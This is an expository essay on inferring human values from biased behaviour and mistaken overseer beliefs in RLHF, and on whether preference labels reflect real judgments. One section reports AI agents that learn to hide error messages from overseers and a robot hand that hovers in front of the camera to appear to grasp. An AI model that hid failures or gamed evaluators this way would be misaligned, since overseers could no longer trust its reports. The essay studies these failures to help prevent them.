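Researchers can list the biases they consider likely and use Bayes' rule to infer which are present, instead of allowing every possible planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for a simulated person walking through a small town to find somewhere to eat. The person may have false beliefs about which restaurants are open, and may also be time-inconsistent, meaning they make plans and later abandon them.

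The model produces this inconsistency by dividing the value of anything d steps away by 1 + k × d, where k sets how impatient the person is. With a k of 1 and steps of one day, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are delayed by 30 days, they are worth 3.2 and 3.4, so the person prefers to wait for the $110, but will switch to the $100 once the 30 days have passed.

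Suppose a donut gives a person 12 on arrival and −10 in regret one step later, while a vegetarian cafe gives 5 on arrival and another 5 one step later. The donut store is three steps away and the cafe is five. From the start, the donut is worth 12/4 − 10/5 = 1 and the cafe 5/6 + 5/7 = 1.5, so the person sets out for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, the donut is worth 12 − 10/2 = 7 and the cafe, now two steps away, is worth 5/3 + 5/4 = 2.9, so the person buys a donut.

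Evans and colleagues call a person who fails to foresee temptation "Naive". A "Sophisticated" person expects to be tempted by the donut store and takes a longer route to avoid it. The model considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, type of person and random error, and infers how probable each combination is from the route the person walks.

In one test, the person ate at a donut store on two walks and took the long way to the cafe on a third. A model without time inconsistency inferred that they preferred donuts and attributed the third walk to error. The full model gave a 59% probability that they preferred the cafe, because temptation could explain both the donuts and the detour. When Evans and colleagues showed the same three walks to 50 people, 54% judged that the person preferred the cafe, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 points either way, so the judges may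 have been evenly split.

The judges' explanations also depended on what they knew about the person. In another experiment, 120 people saw either the walk that ended at the donut store or the detour. They knew that the person had accurate information, and they had already seen two trips suggesting that the person liked the cafe. They rated temptation, or the effort to avoid it, as the best explanation. Another 71 people, who explained similar walks without this background, more often wrote that the person did not know about a closer donut store, wrongly thought the noodle shop was open, or simply preferred one donut store to the other. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation.

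The model's conclusions depend on the assumption that impatience is a bias. It defines a person's preferences as what they would choose if distance in time did not matter. Someone who lives for the moment would take the same walks but might say that the donut was worth it and that the plan to eat at the cafe was the mistake. The comparison with human judges shows only how far people share the assumption, and the vote was close. There was also no real person whose preferences could serve as the right answer. Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard than human judgment is a priority for future work.

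A person's bias can make their values easier to infer, provided the observer assumes the correct bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward they preferred, so their move would not reveal their preference. An optimistic person would take the risk and head for the reward they liked more, so an observer who knew about the optimism would learn their preference from a single move.

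### Learning the bias from known goals

Researchers who list biases by hand may list the wrong ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. The student probably underestimated the work. A system that assumed the student was impatient might instead conclude that they enjoy writing through the night, and delete the draft so that they could do it again.

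Shah and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to learn the planner from behaviour. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around grids with rewards and penalties in seven squares. Some demonstrators were rational, and others were short-sighted, impatient, or too confident or too cautious about the risk of slipping into the wrong square. Half of the 12 kinds also made random errors.

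In one method, the researchers gave the network the rewards for 7,000 grids. The network learned how the demonstrator acted on those rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 other grids. Another method had no known rewards and had to learn both the rewards and how the demonstrator acted on them. To give this method a sensible starting point, the researchers first trained the network to imitate a rational agent. They scored each method by the percentage of the maximum true reward someone could earn by acting on the inferred rewards. They also tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's moves after the walls had changed.

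These are the results for an impatient demonstrator of the Naive kind:

| Method | Reward earned | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74% | 59% |
| Network that assumes perfect rationality | 86% | 60% |
| Planner learned from known rewards | 91% | 59% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, rational start | 88% | 62% |
| Planner and rewards learned together, no rational start | 3% | 71% |
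| Exact calculation that assumes perfect rationality | 96% | 25% |

For all 12 demonstrators, the network without the rational start predicted behaviour better than any other method but learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted. This illustrates the theorem, because a wrong reward function and a wrong planner can together fit behaviour very well. The exact calculation predicted only a quarter of the moves but recovered the rewards almost perfectly. A developer who chose the method that best predicted behaviour would have picked the worst one for learning values.

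The method without known rewards, then, benefited from assuming that demonstrators are close to rational. Learning the bias added little for this demonstrator, but it helped more on average over all 12, where the method with known rewards earned 90% and the network that assumed noisy rationality earned 80%. The exact calculation did best for demonstrators who made no random errors, even the biased ones, but it earned as little as 9% for some who made random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's imprecise planning reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it.

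In reviews of AI outputs, an item with an agreed answer can play the role of a known reward. A developer could mix in essays that a panel had already scored and use them to measure how far the AI's suggestions shift each overseer's scores. These essays could also show whether deferring to the AI makes overseers more accurate, by bringing their scores closer to the panel's than the ones they would have given alone. If it does, the developer has a reason to treat the entered 70 as the considered judgment.

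This assumes the overseer behaves the same way on other essays. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption very strong, because people may have different biases in different tasks. Suppose the pull is 0.5 on the panel's essays, and on a new essay the AI proposes 90 and the overseer enters 75. The overseer's own judgment would be 60 if the pull were still 0.5, but 70 if it were 0.25 on this essay. The demonstrators in the experiment had the same bias in every grid, so the results do not show how much a change in bias would reduce accuracy.

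### When the subject's values are on record

Experimenters can't assign values to people, but they can at least instruct language models to hold them. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave three language models written descriptions of 24 sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment. The models then played three games in which each decision affected their own earnings, a partner's earnings, the gap between the two, and the environment.

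Abels and colleagues inferred how much weight each model gave to these outcomes, along with five ways its decisions could depart from its values: choosing imprecisely, discounting the future, looking only one step ahead, repeating its last move and acting at random. As with the reliability parameter in the noisily rational model, the choices cannot fix the overall scale, because doubling every weight and halving the precision predicts the same behaviour. The researchers therefore made the weights add up to one, which does not change which outcomes the model prefers. They also chose priors that favour nearly optimal decisions, so the analysis attributes a choice to error only when the data support that explanation.

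The inferred weights correlated with the instructed ones at 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games, but individual estimates could be far off. When the instructions were to value only the environment, the inferred environmental weight averaged 0.99 in one game and 0.88 in another, but 0.42 in a game about sharing a limited resource. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in that game. Restraint there can also both protect the resource and raise the player's earnings, so the same move can indicate either motive.

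Inferring values and errors together predicted new choices better than assuming that the models held exactly the values in their instructions, even when the researchers fitted the errors separately. It also did better than inferring values while assuming nearly perfect decisions. Better prediction is weak evidence that the inferred values are right, because Shah and colleagues' best predictor had learned the wrong rewards. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish a unique way to separate preferences from decision-making.

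Comparing results across games gives better evidence. Weights inferred in one game matched those inferred in another about as closely as the written instructions did. An explanation that confused a value with an error would often fail when the incentives changed. But some wrong explanations would fit the moves in every game, because a model with the opposite values that always chose badly would make the same moves as one that chose well. Abels and colleagues rule this out by assuming that precision is never negative.

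The inferred values also depended on the task. Without any instructions about priorities, the models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own in a set of one-off choices, but almost no weight in the games. The two sets of values differed even though both analyses allowed for decision errors.

The games had an advantage over most reviews of AI outputs because the researchers told each language model exactly how its partner would behave and used the same rule in their analysis. If a player had expected a generous partner and met a selfish one, the researchers could have mistaken that false expectation for a preference.

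## What if the overseer is mistaken about what the AI did or can do?

Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people which of two video clips showed it doing better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be holding the ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

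The evaluators valued the right thing, a grasp, and approved because they believed they were seeing one, but the reward model learned from their approval to reward hovering. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could have interpreted their approval as support for grasping instead. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory of how to interpret feedback from people who misjudge what an AI did.

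### Multiplying beliefs by values

Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the ball is in the hand. Each feature has a true strength, λ, and a strength that the overseer believes it has, ε. The overseer also places a value, v, on each feature. Adding up over all the features gives

true value of a behaviour = sum of λ × v

feedback on a behaviour = sum of ε × v.

Suppose a grasp is worth 10 to the evaluators and nothing else matters to them. When the hand hovers, the true strength of "grasped" is 0 but the believed strength is 1, so the clip gets feedback of 10. Someone who takes the feedback literally concludes that hovering is worth 10. Knowing the believed strength lets them infer instead that grasping is worth 10, multiply by the true strength of 0, and correctly value hovering at 0.

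A belief model lists features with the strengths the overseer believes they have. It describes what the overseer thinks the AI did, which may differ from what it actually did. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't reveal values, so the theory has to assume a link between them, which is that overseers apply their values to what they believe. This assumption would not hold for an overseer who also stopped early to save effort.

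Even a perfect model of an overseer's beliefs may not be enough to recover their values. Suppose an overseer reviews an AI's answers to factual questions and assumes that confident answers are correct and hesitant ones are wrong. The overseer then believes that every answer is either both correct and confident (strength 1 for each feature) or neither (strength 0 for each). If confident answers get feedback 2 points higher than hesitant ones, the values of the two features must add up to 2. Correctness could be worth 2 and confidence 0, or the reverse, or 5 and −3.

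A confident wrong answer is worth 0 under the first of these possibilities, 2 under the second and −3 under the third. More feedback of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the sum, but it would not show how to divide it.

To state this in general, we can put the believed strengths in a table, E, with a row for each behaviour and a column for each feature, and the true strengths in a similar table, Λ. If the values change by some amounts d, the feedback changes by E × d. When E × d is zero for every behaviour, no feedback can reveal the change. Mathematicians call the set of all such changes the kernel of E, or ker E. In the example, it contains every change that raises the value of correctness and lowers the value of confidence by the same amount. The developer may also know that only some values are possible, which Lang and Forré represent with a set V. The part of the value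 function that stays undetermined is then

Λ(ker E ∩ V).

We take every change in values that V allows but feedback can't reveal, and calculate how much it would alter the true value of each behaviour. If none of these changes would alter the true value of any behaviour, there is no ambiguity, and Lang and Forré call the belief model complete.

The ambiguity about confident answers would disappear if the overseer saw an answer they believed was correct but hesitant, because their feedback would then show how much they value correctness alone. It would also disappear if the developer knew that the overseer placed no value on confidence for its own sake. The ambiguity would be harmless if the AI's confident answers really were always correct and its hesitant ones always wrong, since only the sum of the two values would matter. But if the AI learns during training to sound confident when it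 is wrong, how much the overseer values correctness and confidence separately will matter again.

An overseer can also miss a feature altogether, such as a vulnerability in computer code, to use one of Lang and Forré's examples. If an overseer never noticed any vulnerabilities, the believed strength would always be 0, and their feedback would be the same whether they considered vulnerabilities trivial or disastrous.

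Suppose an overseer notices vulnerabilities in short programs but misses them in long ones. Their feedback on the short programs might show that they value a vulnerability at −20. A developer who finds a vulnerability in a long program that the overseer approved can then take 20 points off that program's score. Feedback on work that people can check could therefore help evaluate work that they can't, as long as the developer has another way to find out what the work contains.

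### When the overseer sees only part of what happened

The theory grew out of earlier work on overseers who see only part of what an AI does. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that installs software on a user's computer while the overseer sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the log contains nothing about a package, the overseer can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

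Suppose the overseer values skipping the package at 0, a failure with a visible error at −4 and a hidden failure at −6. If they think there is a 50% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure, the log has an expected value of 0.5 × −6 + 0.5 × 0, or −3. They therefore prefer it to a log with an error, and an agent trained on their preferences learns to hide errors. If they put the chance at 90%, the silent log is worth −5.4 and they prefer the visible error, even though their values are the same.

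Lang and colleagues build this into the noisily rational model by replacing the value of each option with its expected value, given what the overseer saw:

P(log A over log B) = sigmoid(β × (expected value given A − expected value given B)).

Standard RLHF doesn't account for what the overseer believes happened, so it trains an AI to do what looks best to the overseer. Lang and colleagues proved that if the resulting AI is worse than the best possible one, it must have at least one of two faults. The proof covers cases where the same events always produce the same observations.

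One fault is deceptive inflation, in which the AI looks better because the overseer overestimates it more. Hiding errors is an example. The definition does not require an intent to deceive. The other fault is overjustification, in which the AI gives up something of real value to stop the overseer from underestimating it. For example, a package might install silently unless the AI asks for a detailed log, which the overseer would rather not read. If the overseer suspects that no output means the AI skipped the package, the AI learns to print the log anyway.

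The researchers then tested whether taking the overseer's beliefs into account would help. They used a simulated overseer whose beliefs they knew exactly and tried two versions of each example. Training that accounted for the overseer's beliefs produced the best behaviour in three of the four cases, while standard training produced it in none.

The method failed in one version of the hidden-error example because some ambiguity remained. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had chosen to discard error messages, so feedback on that log reveals only an average of the values of success in the two cases. Suppose the overseer thinks that 90% of these logs come from agents that would have shown any errors, and their feedback implies that the log is worth 10. Success could be worth 10 in both cases, but it could also be worth 9 when the agent would have shown errors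 and 19 when it would have hidden them, because 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 19 is also 10. An agent trained on the second pair of values would hide errors on purpose. The other version had the same ambiguity, and the researchers attributed the method's success there to luck.

In the example with the long log, the feedback did determine the values, because Lang and colleagues had assumed that the value of a sequence of events is the sum of the values of the situations in it. This assumption ruled out every alternative that the feedback alone would have allowed. The set V serves the same purpose in the later theory. Without enough restrictions of this kind, using a correct belief model can lead to worse behaviour than ignoring the overseer's beliefs. The researchers constructed a case in which this happens for some of the values that fit the feedback.

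This earlier theory requires the overseer to have a probability for every possible sequence of events, given each thing they might see. Nobody who skims a log of several thousand lines has beliefs that detailed. Lang and colleagues suggested instead modelling people's expectations about the features that matter to them, and Lang and Forré built their theory on such features. This also lets the theory cover overseers who see everything but misunderstand it, like the one who reads a whole program and misses the vulnerability.

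### Beliefs about what the AI can do

An overseer can understand everything in a video clip and still be wrong about what the AI would do next. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* with a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road well away from it. In the clips, the car drives safely on both. The short road is better for a car that will always drive this well, but a less capable car may go over the edge when it tries to repeat the drive, or soon after the clip ends.

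A common way to model preferences between clips is to add up the rewards for what happened in each. Another, the regret-based model, judges each action by how good it would be if the AI acted perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues' belief-based preference model replaces the perfect AI with the one the overseer imagines:

P(clip 1 over clip 2) = sigmoid(α × (believed advantage of clip 1 − believed advantage of clip 2)).

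The advantage of an action is how much better it is, including its later consequences, than what the imagined AI would usually do in the same situation. A clip's advantage is the sum of its actions' advantages, with later actions usually counting for less. The parameter α sets how reliably the overseer chooses the clip with the higher advantage.

Suppose the overseer values arriving by the short road at 10, arriving by the long road at 5 and going over the cliff at −100. If they think the car has a 1% chance of going over on the short road, that road is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100, or 8.9. With an α of 1, they choose it 98% of the time. If they think the chance is 10%, the short road is worth −1 and they almost always choose the long one. A reward model that left out this belief would represent the more worried overseer as caring less about arriving early.

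Overseers who judge each clip as though the AI were perfect might show most clearly what they want, but if the AI then learns to take the cliff road and can't drive well enough, it will crash. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal beliefs as those that lead to the best AI that training on the given pairs of clips can produce. They use this ideal to measure how much damage mistaken beliefs can do, and don't propose calculating it in practice.

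They proved a limit on the damage. If the overseer misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained AI's expected total reward falls short of the ideal by at most

δ / (1 − γ),

where γ sets how much the future counts. With a γ of 0.9, a reward one step later counts for 90% as much, and an error of 2 can cost at most 20. With a γ of 0.99, it can cost up to 200. If the overseer makes several errors, the largest one sets the limit.

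This is a worst case, in which the AI faces the misjudged situation at every step. A more precise bound accounts for how often the AI faces it. If that situation makes up 1% of the AI's time, weighted by how much each moment counts, the limit with a γ of 0.9 falls from 20 to 0.2. Misjudging the AI's ability on a road it rarely takes therefore does little harm. The bounds assume that the AI learns what to do in each situation separately. In a neural network, a mistaken preference about one road could also change how the car drives on others.

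To see what happens when overseers misjudge an AI's ability, the researchers simulated an AI crossing a small grid with a goal and two cliffs. The AI made a fixed share of its moves at random, and a simulated overseer labelled its behaviour while assuming a share that was sometimes wrong. The table shows the average reward that the trained AI earned:

| Share of random moves the overseer assumed | Actual share 0% | Actual share 10% | Actual share 30% | Actual share 50% |
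|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Correct beliefs gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the AI that made 10% of its moves at random, which did better when the overseer assumed it was perfect. Bigger mistakes by the overseer did not always do more harm. For the AI that moved at random half the time, assuming a 10% rate of random moves gave a worse result than assuming 0%.

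Underestimating the AI also reduced its reward more here than overestimating it did. An overseer who wrongly thought a perfect AI was unreliable reduced its reward by 4.4 to 6.2 points, while one who thought the least reliable AI was perfect reduced its reward by only 1.1. The relative losses would probably be different if crashes carried a larger penalty or were easier to avoid.

### Do people's labels depend on these beliefs?

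Dandekar and colleagues also tested whether changing people's beliefs about a self-driving car would change their preferences. They randomly assigned 259 people to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car obey the traffic laws and overtake a slower car safely. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. The third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in all of them, but in each pair it drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other.

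The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks and evened up the groups, which left 46 people in each. Those who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more strongly than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015), though the researchers call the effect small. If we picked one person at random from each group, the odds would be roughly two to one, ignoring ties, that the person who had seen the crash gave the more cautious answers.

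The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others. So the experiment shows that the two videos had different effects, but not whether the crash made people more cautious than usual, the safe drive made them less cautious, or both.

The researchers analysed only the answers that people said they were extremely confident in, because they had found that less confident answers often come from people who are rushing or not paying attention. But the videos may have affected people's confidence as well as their preferences. Suppose two people choose the same clips, half of them cautious and half faster. If the crash makes one person less sure about the faster clips, the analysis drops some of those answers, and that person looks more cautious than the other. Analysing all the answers as well would show whether this changes the results.

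The crash might also have made people think more about the dangers of driving in general, without changing their opinion of this car. To check, the researchers had asked participants right after the video which skills the car should learn, and used GPT-4 to rate how safe they seemed to think the car was. The ratings were lower in the group that had seen the crash, so the video probably changed beliefs about the car. It may also have changed how much people cared about safety, and the researchers can't separate the two effects using the preferences alone.

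If the videos changed only beliefs, though, this kind of experiment could help a developer recover values. Suppose overseers value the time saved by the faster clip at s and a crash at −C, and think the faster clip adds a probability p of a crash. With an α of 1, the log odds that they choose the faster clip are

s − p × C.

A single group gives one equation with two unknowns. But suppose people who saw the safe drive put the added risk at 2% and choose the faster clip with log odds of 1, while people who saw the crash put the risk at 10% and choose the faster clip with log odds of −1. Subtracting the second group's equation from the first's gives 0.08 × C = 2, so C is 25 and s is 1.5.

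To do this, the developer needs to know how likely each group thought a crash was. If the developer thought the second group had put the risk at 6%, they would get a C of 50 and an s of 2, and conclude that the overseers minded a crash twice as much as they really did. Dandekar and colleagues' ratings show which group thought the car was safer, but not the probabilities that the calculation requires.

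### Working without an exact belief model

The main objection to these methods is that nobody has an exact description of what an overseer believes. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that beliefs differ between people. How much people rely on an AI gives some evidence of how much they trust it, but not of what they thought they saw in a particular video or program.

A slightly wrong belief model may still be good enough. Lang and colleagues proved that if the exact belief model would leave no ambiguity, small enough errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. How small the model's errors must be depends on how clearly the overseer's beliefs distinguish the features.

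Suppose an overseer assumes that confident answers are correct, and values correctness at 2 and confidence at 0. They see an answer that seems a little less confident than usual. The developer thinks the overseer's beliefs about this answer have strengths of 1 for correctness and 0.9 for confidence, but the strength for correctness is actually 0.95. The overseer's feedback is therefore 0.95 × 2, or 1.9, compared with 2 for a fully confident answer. The developer attributes the whole difference to confidence and concludes that the overseer values correctness and confidence at 1 each. Because the developer misjudged one belief by 0.05, they rate a confident wrong answer half as good as a confident correct one.

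If the answer had been completely hesitant, with a believed strength of 0 for confidence, the same error would have given values of 1.9 and 0.1. So before relying on a rough belief model, a developer needs outputs that overseers clearly believe have one feature but not the other.

Lang and Forré offer another way around the problem, which they call belief model covering. The developer doesn't need the overseer's exact belief model, because a broader one that covers it can be enough. A broader model covers the overseer's if, for any values the overseer might have, it contains some values that give the same feedback and the same true value for every behaviour. At least one set of values that matches the feedback must therefore be right. If the broader model is also complete, all the matching values agree on the true value of every behaviour, so the developer can use any of them.

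For example, an overseer might think only about an answer's overall accuracy, which they value at 4 and judge as the average of how good its facts and its reasoning are. A developer who doesn't know this could use a model with separate features for facts and reasoning. Giving each feature a value of 2 produces exactly the same feedback and true values, so the developer doesn't need to know which concepts the overseer uses.

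Covering therefore answers part of the objection. Developers can include features that overseers don't care about, or divide features up differently, but they still have to correctly identify what the overseer believed about each output. For example, if the only feature is "grasped" and the developer thinks the evaluators noticed the gap between the hand and the ball, no value for a grasp can explain why the evaluators approved of hovering.

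A longer list of features also makes it harder to determine from feedback how much the overseer values each one. If an overseer cares only about correctness, a belief model with that one feature is complete. Adding confidence as a second feature gives a model that still covers the original, but the new model is incomplete if the overseer always believes that correctness and confidence occur together. A developer who isn't sure whether overseers care about confidence has to include it, and then needs feedback on cases where the overseer believes that one is present without the other.

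A model can predict feedback well without covering the overseer. A model in which evaluators simply like to see the hand in front of the ball would predict their approval of the robot perfectly, but it would give hovering a high value. To test for covering, the developer needs some outputs whose true value they already know, such as clips that evaluators have also watched from another angle.

Lang and Forré propose finding the features with a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data. When the model processes a text or video, it computes many numbers, called its internal representations, which may capture many of the concepts people use. In outline, a developer would compute these numbers from everything the AI did and use them in place of the true strengths. They would also compute them from what the overseer saw and understood, and use those in place of the believed strengths.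 They would then find values that explain the feedback given the believed strengths, and apply those values to the true strengths.

For the robot hand, this could mean giving the foundation model every camera angle to find out what happened, and only the evaluators' angle to estimate what they believed. The overseer's concepts would have to correspond to weighted sums of the model's internal numbers, so that values placed on those numbers could reproduce the overseer's values. The model would also have to make the same mistakes as the evaluators when using only their angle. If it noticed from a shadow that the hand wasn't touching the ball, it would assume the evaluators knew this too, and the developer would again conclude that they liked the hand hovering.

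A more capable foundation model could therefore be better at working out what happened but worse at representing what a less observant person believed. Lang and Forré call their proposal preliminary and invite other researchers to test it, but nobody seems to have published a test yet. The experiments with simulated overseers don't test the proposal, because the researchers already knew exactly what those overseers believed.

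## Do preference labels record a considered judgment?

Lang and Forré's theory allows for overseers who are wrong about what an AI did, but it assumes that they place a definite value on what they think it did, and they may not. In one large feedback dataset, a person saw an AI answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. No single value easily explains all three scores.

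Ghafouri and colleagues use cases like this to argue that developers should check whether a response reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They distinguish four kinds of response:

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example of one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task demands an answer | 10, 50 and 100 for the same greeting |
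| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever seems relevant | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | A misreading or a fault in the task | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the question |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement |

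Collecting more labels helps measure a genuine preference, but adds nothing if the person has no real opinion (a non-attitude). A constructed preference, which the person forms while answering, falls in between. For example, the same person might judge the neutral answer about Kanye West to be balanced or evasive. Either rating would reflect something they care about, but would not predict well how they would rate the answer next time.

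Consistent answers can also mislead. If one overseer always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will give stable ratings, but they will be rating different qualities.

### Answers without opinions

The idea of a non-attitude comes from survey research. The political scientist Philip Converse studied repeated interviews with the same Americans between 1956 and 1960. On some issues, people's answers in one interview barely predicted their answers in the next. Converse concluded in 1964 that a minority held firm opinions on these issues and the rest were answering more or less at random.

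Preference labels were more stable than that in one small test. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI responses to their own past questions, and ten of them repeated some of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

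If we ignore ties, two very different groups of people could produce that 68%. People in the first group have a fixed preference in 36% of comparisons and choose at random in the rest, so they repeat their choice in 36% + 32% of cases. People in the second favour one response in every comparison but choose it only 80% of the time, so they repeat their choice in 0.8² + 0.2² of cases, which is also 68%. A third session would not distinguish the groups, because both would make the same choice all three times in 52% of cases. With a fourth session, the figures would differ slightly, at 44% for the first group and 41% for the second.

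One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues is that the second group fits the Bradley-Terry model well. On this view, someone who chooses A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which a reward model can represent as a score gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this interpretation is often reasonable when people weigh legitimate considerations differently each time. But someone with no preference might also choose A 75% of the time because it usually appears first, which would produce the same gap.

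### Preferences that depend on the question

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, rather than recall one they already have. In a 1971 experiment, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a larger win. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the amount of money at stake. The choice and the prices both reflect things people care about, but no single pair of values for the two bets explains both.

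Preference labels and ratings can conflict in the same way. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four AI models side by side, then ranked the four conversations and rated each from 0 to 100. The conversation they ranked first was also the one they rated highest 69% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. In the other 31%, a developer using the rankings would have picked a different winner from one using the ratings, though many of these may have been close calls.

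### Inconsistency in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. The greeting comes from one of them, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which 1,500 people talked to AI models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated up to four replies at a time on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers converted each slider position into a score from 1 to 100.

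Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in which the same person rated very similar content twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of the 136 involved identical replies, and people can reasonably score different replies differently. The researchers therefore examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and AI model were all the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

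The researchers classified only inconsistent ratings, so these figures do not mean that 57% of preference data consists of non-attitudes. They also identified non-attitudes partly by whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so they put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like in that category.

Another possible explanation is that raters scored each reply relative to the others PRISM showed on the same screen. Someone with a stable preference could then give the same greeting 10 when the other replies were warmer and 100 when they were worse. Looking at those other replies would help to test this.

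The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), which asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Most of the requests were deliberately chosen to be borderline. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs that they considered the same request in different words. A person's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to the reworded version.

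Averaging over many people cancels out such differences for the software question but not for the reactor request. For two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48 and 49. For the two reactor requests, 24% did so, and the averages were 80 and 65. However, a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. One version of the reactor request asks how to increase reactivity "rapidly" while ignoring alarms, and the other asks how to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdowns, so some people may have seen a real difference.

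### What filtering out inconsistent people can show

To see whether inconsistency affects overall verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues gave each person in PluriHarms an inconsistency score. They grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy or child harm, and measured how much a person's ratings varied within each theme. They divided this by how much the same person's ratings varied across random sets of requests. A score well below 1 means the person gives similar ratings to requests on the same theme, which the researchers take as a sign of stable preferences.

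The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests an average of 13 points more harmful than the other half did. The paper's abstract incorrectly describes this difference as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators. If the groups are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by half as much, or about 6.6 points.

According to the abstract, filtering also changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The researchers simulated small labelling teams by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote on whether each request was harmful, with 50 as the threshold. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two (28 requests), but only the first 17 changes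 came from filtering out the less consistent half. Dropping a random half of the annotators would probably change some verdicts too, because so many of the requests were borderline.

The inconsistency score may also be high for overseers who judge carefully. Suppose one overseer rates each request by how dangerous it is, giving three privacy requests 10, 50 and 90 and three child-harm requests the same ratings. Another gives every privacy request 40 and every child-harm request 90 without considering the details. The first overseer's inconsistency score is above 1, which the researchers would read as a sign of weak or absent preferences, and the second's is 0. Requests on one theme in PluriHarms can differ greatly in severity, so ratings that vary within a theme may be what a developer wants.

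Filtering therefore shows that the choice of annotators affects the verdict, but it doesn't show which verdict is better. The less consistent annotators were also more permissive. If these annotators believed that most of the requests were harmless, filtering them out would remove a point of view along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering would improve a reward model.

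### When people don't notice that their choice has changed

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. People missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the experiment with AI responses. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs and chose the better response. After ten of these choices, they were shown one response, told they had selected it, and asked to explain why. In four of those ten cases, it was the response they had rejected. Participants said something was wrong in only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected by this measure. Most participants (39 of 50) did not object to any swap.

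Nine people who had not objected to any swaps during the task had still noticed them, and described them in a questionnaire at the end. The explanations also suggest that people remembered more than they reported. In 69 of the 200 cases, people gave reasons that matched the response they had originally chosen. In 42, the reasons matched the swapped response, and in 71 they were too vague to tell.

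Someone who fails to notice a swap may still have had a preference. They made their choice before the swap, and a developer would normally record that choice correctly. They may have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they picked. The 69 explanations that matched the original choice suggest that people had reasons for at least some of these choices.

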